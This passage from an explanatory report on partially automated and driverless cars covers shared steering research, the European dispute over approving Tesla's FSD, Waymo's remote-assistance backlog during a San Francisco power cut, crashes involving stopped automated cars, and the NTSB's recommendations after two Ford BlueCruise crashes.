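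Drivers can still have trouble when steering guidance fails. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, compared guidance that was always on with guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre. They unexpectedly switched the guidance off near the end of each of the 32 participants' drives. Continuous guidance had kept the car closer to the centre of the lane, but drivers steered worse briefly after losing it. Drivers with the occasional guidance did not have this problem, presumably because they had been doing most of the steering themselves.

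Both experiments were about steering, and neither tested whether shared control would help a driver notice a stopped car. Merely holding the wheel did not help on the Volvo test track, where the car steered itself. If shared control helps, it is probably because the driver has to keep making decisions.

Some manufacturers are moving in this direction. King (2026) writes in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* that Mercedes's new Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, lets drivers "nudge" the car through awkward situations. Being able to adjust the car's path without switching the automation off may keep drivers more involved, but a journalist's road test cannot establish that.

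### The European dispute over hands-free driving

Regulators can also keep drivers involved by limiting where they may let go of the wheel. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers "driver control assistance systems", sets the main European rules for Level 2 cars. A manufacturer whose system does not fit the rules can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. The applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Ford used this procedure to get BlueCruise approved for hands-free driving on motorways.

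In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) for motorways and city streets after more than 18 months of testing. RDW warned that the European version was not comparable to the American one. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that "continuous and strict monitoring" makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance.

The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, disputes this. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports the claimed benefit, and that independent research has found no benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

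RDW has published one figure. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that by June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands with the software "without any relevant incidents". Tesla claims a rate of one major collision every 5.3 million miles for FSD, which would mean about three over that distance. Whether RDW's statement means there were no major collisions depends on what it counts as relevant. The distance is also far too short to measure the risk of death. Ordinary driving would cause about 0.1 deaths over the same distance, at roughly the Dutch average of five per billion kilometres.

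The authorities' sharpest disagreement was about speed. Drivers could set the system to exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent, and Sweden's transport administration said that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed this ability. On a rural road with an 80 km/h limit, such a margin allows 120 km/h. If an obstacle becomes visible 100 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 m/s², the driver has this much time to notice it, diagnose the problem and start braking:

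| Speed | Time to reach the obstacle | Time needed for braking | Time left for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 4.5 s | 1.6 s | 2.9 s |
| 88 km/h (10% over) | 4.1 s | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 120 km/h (50% over) | 3.0 s | 2.4 s | 0.6 s |

Almost no supervisor could act in 0.6 seconds. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved cutting the system's speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent in November. The lower margin gives the driver more time to act without requiring more attention.

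*Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, in Dagens PS, reports that a Finnish official asked in emails obtained by Reuters whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. The question was fair, because a car that can brake at only 2 m/s² needs about 123 metres to stop from that speed. A Danish official was impressed by how the system handled Copenhagen's rush hour. Both officials could be right, because good performance in dense, slow traffic is weak evidence of how the system would handle ice.

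Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The member states could vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

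ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the states vote yes, EU law requires the Commission to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171. An exemption for one company, based on a safety file that the public cannot read, could therefore become the starting point for the rule that covers all manufacturers.

### Doing without a driver in the car

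Driverless taxis have no supervisor on board, but staff elsewhere can help. When Waymo's software cannot determine, for example, whether cones have closed a lane, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the suggestion.

Remote workers help a car only when it can safely wait. A driver in the seat, with the road in view, typically takes two or three seconds to take over. A remote worker first has to receive images over a mobile network and work out where the car is, so the car must handle every fast emergency itself.

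Sharing remote workers among many cars works well if requests are rare and arrive at different times. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, an average of 30 cars in a fleet of 1,000 need help at any moment, so 40 workers might usually be enough. But if all 1,000 cars need help at once and each request takes a minute, those 40 workers need 25 minutes to handle them all.

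On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm this first. Waymo later said that a surge of these requests had caused a backlog and that the delays had added to the congestion. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

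The power cut was a common-mode failure, in Perrow's terms. The cars were far apart and working independently, but they shared a small pool of helpers, and one event caused them all to need help. The system had enough slack to handle isolated problems but not a shared one. Adding staff would help, but a company would have to pay them to be idle on most days. Waymo could also reduce requests by letting the software proceed without confirmation, but that would rely more on the software being right.

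### When stopping is dangerous

Level 3 and driverless cars both rely on stopping as a last resort, but a stop can create a new hazard. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, the car then moved towards the kerb to clear the lane. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking traffic, but in this case it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

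*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 that involved the opposite danger, a car standing in a live lane. On 6 October, at about 9:25 p.m., a Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped it, pushing it into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit another stationary Model 3 from behind on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

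The public learned of the link to automation only when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Those reports list the cars' speed as zero and the driver assistance as "verified engaged". Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version, so the public cannot tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD.

Nobody outside Tesla can say why the cars stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system was controlling the car. In the first case, the automation created the danger. In the second, it may have stopped the car to protect a driver who could not respond, but in a dangerous place. Tesla's data could probably distinguish between the two.

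A stationary car on a fast road at night is also what the Ford in San Antonio hit. As more cars stop by themselves, other partially automated cars may encounter more of the obstacles they handle worst. UN Regulation 157 lets a car change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder or a refuge area. This is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to detect traffic approaching from behind and change lanes when something has already gone wrong.

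### What each remedy leaves unsolved

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, alerts and lockouts | The driver looks at the road more, and so may notice a hazard sooner | The driver may see the hazard and still expect the car to deal with it |
| Takeover requests with a long time budget | The driver has time to return from another activity | The car must recognise its limits early and handle any sudden hazard itself |
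| Shared steering and limits on hands-free use | The driver keeps practising and making decisions | Drivers may still rely on the guidance, and they gain less convenience |
| Driverless cars with remote advisers | Nobody has to take over within seconds | The car must handle every emergency, and one event can overwhelm the advisers |

Lower speeds help with all four because they give a person or a machine more time to respond and reduce the harm when the response is late. They also add almost nothing to the manufacturer's equipment costs, though buyers may object.

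### The NTSB's recommendations

After its investigation of the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford.

| Addressee | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including how it should work with emergency braking and what its maximum speeds should be |
| NHTSA | Require Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes |
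| NHTSA | Require them to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new cars |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new cars, and limit speeding |

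The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. It did not recommend a ban on hands-free driving. Most of the measures that would change the car aim to keep the driver attentive, but this is the approach with the clearest evidence that people can comply and still crash. The proposals on speed and emergency braking may do more in such cases because they do not depend on the driver understanding the situation. The data requirements would make it possible to learn which of the other measures work, though they would not prevent crashes directly.

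The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. It asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July 2026. Ford responded publicly to the investigation by saying that it had found no defects in BlueCruise. The government's record on earlier requests is mixed. In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define what data automated cars should record, and asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB has now closed both requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them. It judged NHTSA's response to its 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring acceptable, but the United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. A recent federal standard for emergency braking covers situations like the two Ford crashes, but cars already on the road will keep their existing braking systems.
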